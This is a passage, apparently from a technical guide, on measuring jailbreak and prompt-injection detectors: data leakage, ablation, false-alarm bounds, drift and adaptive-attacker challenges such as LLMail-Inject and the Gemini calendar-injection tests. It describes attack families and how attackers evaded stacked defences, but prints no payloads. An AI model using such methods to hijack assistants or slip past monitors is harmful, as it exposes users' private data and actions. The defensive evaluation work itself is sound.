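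Even after near-copies are removed, a test can overstate a detector's performance if its prompts come from the same collections as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Its AUC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole collection at a time and tested on that. Eleven of the collections contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising a collection's format. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Five of the collections that contain both attacks and benign prompts still had an average gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two kinds of test, so using mixed collections doesn't solve the problem.

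When the data is split by date, everything the detector has learned, including the attack store, the accounts' baselines and the thresholds, must predate the first test item. Without a split by account, some of a security trainer's requests may be in the training data with the label "benign" and the rest in the test. A classifier may then clear the test requests because it recognises the trainer's style, and the test will understate false alarms for other trainers. Developers should split the data before adding paraphrases, or a paraphrase of a training prompt may end up in the test.

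### Removing one signal at a time

Removing one signal at a time, known as ablation, measures what each adds to the rest. After each removal, the operator should adjust the thresholds until the false-alarm rate returns to its earlier level.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) allows such a comparison. The researchers held a public challenge to hijack a simulated email assistant, then ran four detectors on 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call its email-sending tool. The detectors were a text classifier from Microsoft, an LLM judge and two versions of TaskTracker, which checks how a model's activations change when it reads outside text. The combination flags an email if any detector does.

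| Detectors in use | Attacks caught | Attacks missed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.8% | 50 |
| Without the text classifier | 99.7% | 75 |
| Without TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 99.8% | 50 |
| Without TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 99.7% | 75 |
| Without the judge | 95.6% | 1,100 |

The text classifier catches 60% of the attacks by itself but adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the other three signals. An operator who saw only the 60% would greatly overestimate its value in this combination. Removing one signal at a time can also mislead when two signals can replace each other, as two versions of the same detector might, so it is worth removing both at once. With the other two signals removed, the text classifier and the judge still catch 99.6% of the attacks.

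These percentages are per email, and a persistent attacker sends many. The judge alone catches 99.4%. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past it, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting past at least once. The operator should therefore count whole campaigns and record how far each one gets before detection, as Brown and colleagues did by measuring harmful steps completed. An alarm after the attacker's last step may help an investigation, but it comes too late to prevent the attack.

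### What a small test can show

Suppose a detector flags none of 500 benign prompts. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)⁵⁰⁰, assuming that the prompts are independent. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the usual upper limit. For n prompts without a false alarm,

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 500 prompts this is 0.6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms a day for the hypothetical assistant. Prakash and colleagues reported perfect precision, but their test included only 56 benign prompts.

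| Benign prompts tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Prompts from the same account are not independent, which raises the limit. Suppose the 500 prompts come from 25 accounts with 20 prompts each, and false alarms within an account have a correlation of 0.2. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel also applies here, and gives about 4.2 independent prompts per account, or 104 in total. The limit then rises to about 2.9%.

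Detection rates are just as uncertain. A detector that catches 45 of 50 campaigns has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

When testers compare two versions of a detector on the same campaigns, only the campaigns that one version catches and the other misses matter. Suppose adding account history catches eight campaigns the old version missed but loses two that it caught. If account history made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, while a split of ten to none would occur only 0.2% of the time. Testers should report both the gains and the losses, since a net gain of six could come from six disagreements or from sixty.

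### Attacks the detector has not seen

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues tested an encoder on unfamiliar jailbreaks in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (October 2025). They withheld one family of attacks at a time, trained the encoder on the others and tested it on the missing family.

| Family withheld from training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
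| Asking it to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 100% |
| Asking it to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 92% |

The detection rate was 98% when the training data included every family. The small loss from withholding a family may understate the loss on unfamiliar attacks, because the second, third and fourth rows are variants of one strategy, in which the prompt claims special privileges for the model. Withholding one of these variants left the other two in the training data. Ethical appeals differ most from the other families and had the lowest detection rate.

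The test was also easier than it appears because many of the family labels came from a classifier with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data under another label. The withheld prompts also came from the same collections as the training prompts. Given Fomin's results, we would withhold the family and the collection together.

A detector can also try to recognise that an unfamiliar attack method has appeared, even if it can't identify the method. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, do this by comparing a model's activations for new attack prompts with those for each known method. For known method k, with nₖ stored examples, they calculate

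pₖ = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new prompt) / (nₖ + 1)

A small pₖ means that the prompt is unusual for method k. For a single prompt from method k, the chance that pₖ is 0.01 or less is at most 1%. But an operator who checks 1,000 such prompts can expect up to ten results that low, even though none comes from a new method. The results also depend on the same stored examples, so their errors are not independent. A test that is valid for one prompt therefore gives no guarantee for a stream of prompts that the detector checks continuously.

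Their detector, Persist-3, averages −ln pₖ over the last ten prompts for each known method. It takes the lowest average, which belongs to the known method that fits best, and raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Qian and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms for this rule, but they choose the threshold from validation data, so the proof does not guarantee any particular alarm rate in use.

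They tested the rule on streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to a withheld method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 46% of these switches, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. If the streams were independent, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.16% per stream, but streams built from the same collections probably share prompts.

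These streams contain only attacks, so the zero does not measure how often honest users would be falsely flagged. Another detector would first have to separate the attacks from ordinary traffic. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to recognise as new, but a detector trained on the known method is also more likely to catch them, so failing to recognise them as new may matter less.

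Qian and colleagues also added Persist-3 to two existing detectors and replayed recorded attacks. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the system stopped rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with MTK, and from 30.4% to 37.4% with Prompt Guard 2. However, the system also sent more of the prompts in these streams for stricter review, an additional 8% with MTK and 12% with Prompt Guard 2. The calculation assumes that this review always prevents the harmful answer.

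### Change over time

A detector that passes every test at launch can get worse as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining every week prevented most of this decline. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. The retrained detector used its own verdicts to label the new prompts, which worked as well as having the correct label for every prompt.

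Self-training only worked when the detector started with enough labelled data, because a detector that learns from its own verdicts also learns from its mistakes. When the researchers labelled one week of data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% for a detector they never retrained.

Retraining would probably work less well against more inventive attackers than it does on this dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, each combined with different forbidden requests. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so the detector has often already learned the template used in a new prompt. On two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

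Piet and colleagues built a second monitor for such cases. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the forbidden request in the prompt with ten others in turn and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a small model then produces. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, because it tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. But it runs only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it cannot prevent the first one.

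The study also shows how wrong labels can distort a test. The benign prompts came from a public record of chatbot conversations, in which the researchers found 54 jailbreaks. If these had stayed labelled "benign", even a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the target of 0.1%. The researchers checked only about 1,200 prompts, all of which had produced a toxic response, so the rest of the data may contain more jailbreaks.

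We would keep one fixed test set and add a new one every month. If detection falls only on the new set, the attacks have probably changed. If it falls on the fixed set, retraining may have made the detector worse at recognising older attacks. The operator should measure false alarms on both, because honest users also change what they ask.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers have defeated many published defences, including layered pipelines, by adapting to them. A fixed collection of old attacks cannot test whether the detector withstands such attackers, so the operator has to let people or software attack the detector itself.

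Microsoft researchers and others organised the LLMail-Inject challenge, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, each an email to a simulated user whose assistant summarised messages or answered questions about them. An attempt succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to the attacker's address and no defence flagged the email. At the fourth and last level, the message had to include a confidential figure from another email.

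Participants knew which defences they faced and received feedback after every attempt. Besides the detectors described above, the defences included spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Abdelnabi and colleagues report how many of the teams that tried the fourth level against GPT-4o mini eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
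|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All four together | 17% |

Stacking the four defences roughly halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence. If the defences had failed independently, only 4.4% of teams would have beaten all of them. Shared weaknesses could explain why more teams succeeded, but so could the mix of teams, since stronger ones were probably more likely to attempt the stacked version.

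The judge's 32% is also a reason to be cautious about results from replayed attacks. The judge caught 99.4% of the emails in the later replay, but most of those emails were not aimed at it, and a team needed only one success. Teams that eventually beat the judge made 506 unsuccessful attempts on average, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the text classifier. The challenge did not penalise failed attempts, but on a live service, several hundred rejected emails from one sender would themselves be a strong signal of an attack.

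Evading detection also seems to make attacks less effective. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones.

In the second phase, no team beat the complete set of defences on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had improved several detectors, added instructions to the system prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks all at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. The attacks had also become harder to detect. The original text classifier caught 60% of those in the first phase but only 43% of those in the second.

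In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software to generate the attacks. In one scenario, the attacker plants text in a shared calendar event. The text is meant to make Gemini, Google's model, copy the user's passport number into the event when the user asks for a summary.

Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. In a test of 1,799 prompts, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. In a similar email scenario, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, so the training had helped there. If the researchers had tested only the old attacks, they would have greatly overestimated the protection in both scenarios.

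They also combined the training with a warning not to reveal private information, which they placed at the end of the prompt. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack method in the calendar scenario.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained to resist attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did better than either part alone, but the warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The warning also suits this test unusually well, because every attack tried to obtain private information. Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against more complicated attacks, and it could obstruct users who want Gemini to share their details. Each rate is for the most successful attack text found in a limited search, so a longer search might find a more successful one. The tests did not include the other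 safeguards that protect Gemini in Google's products.

The same researchers tested eight defences against three attack methods, which gives 24 pairs. In 16 pairs, attacks developed with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight, attacks developed without the defence did better, possibly because the defence made successful attacks harder to find without making the model safer. Testers should therefore use both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

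### Testing account signals

Most public prompt collections can't be used to test signals from account histories, because they don't record who sent a prompt, when, or what else that person sent. A tester can build artificial accounts from separate attack and benign prompts, but the results then depend heavily on the tester's choices about how often attackers attack and how suspicious honest users look.

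The LLMail-Inject records include team identifiers and times, which makes them useful for studying how attackers revise a failed attempt. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase so that near-copies don't appear in both the training and test sets. But every team was attacking, so the records cannot be used to measure how often a detector flags innocent accounts. The teams also had no reason to hide their attempts among ordinary requests.

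Simulated users fill only part of this gap. Piet and colleagues simulated two kinds of attacker to decide which jailbreaks appeared each day. Novices tended to choose the most popular prompts on a jailbreak website, and experienced users chose those gaining votes fastest. This is a reasonable model of how attacks spread, but it does not cover what a person does after a refusal. Simulations also tend to leave out shared accounts, new jobs and seasonal work, which can make honest users look suspicious. False-alarm rates from simulated users are therefore probably too low.

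We would instead run the detector on the operator's own past traffic, without acting on the results, and hire testers to carry out harmless imitations of attack campaigns. Some testers should use new accounts, and others should use accounts with months of ordinary activity. They should mix their attacks with real work and change their methods after a refusal. The imitation campaigns give an estimate of the detection rate, and reviews of the flagged accounts show how many belong to honest users. Even with 50 campaigns, the estimated detection rate would have the wide uncertainty described above.

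### Estimating misses in live traffic

On a live service, the operator can count what the detector flags but not what it misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests gives an estimate:

missed attacks = unflagged requests × share of attacks in the sample

The assistant's original classifier leaves 98,911 requests unflagged each day, including ten attacks. A random sample of 1,000 of these has a 90% chance of containing no attacks. If it contains none, the upper limit on the attack rate among unflagged requests is 0.3%, or about 300 missed attacks a day, so the true detection rate could be as low as 23%. To rule out more than 20 missed attacks a day, reviewers would have to read about 14,800 requests without finding an attack, which would take almost 500 hours at two minutes each.

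Reviewers can find missed attacks with less work by sampling more heavily from the requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that eight of the ten attacks missed each day are among that day's 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. Over 30 days, this group grows to 150,000 requests. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of them, or one in 50, they will find about five attacks. Multiplying by 50 gives an estimate of about 250 missed attacks in the group, close to the true 240.

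The operator should sample some low-scoring requests, because a new kind of attack may score low on every check. If reviewers read 1,000 of these in a month, one attack among them would represent about 2,800 attacks among all low-scoring requests that month. That estimate is far too uncertain to report as a count, but it is a good reason to search for similar requests.

Samples of single requests cannot reveal decomposition attacks, so reviewers also need random samples of whole conversations, accounts and groups of related accounts. These take longer to read, so the samples will be smaller.

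Reviewers miss attacks too. The operator can measure how often by adding known attacks to the sample without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the planted attacks, dividing the estimate by 0.8 corrects for the attacks they miss, provided that the planted attacks are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

In a random review, strangers read the conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything, so the operator should keep the samples small, remove names where possible and log every access. When the customer keeps the text, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for businesses, the provider cannot do this review alone. To learn how many attacks its monitoring misses, it needs customers to check some of their own unflagged traffic and report what they find.
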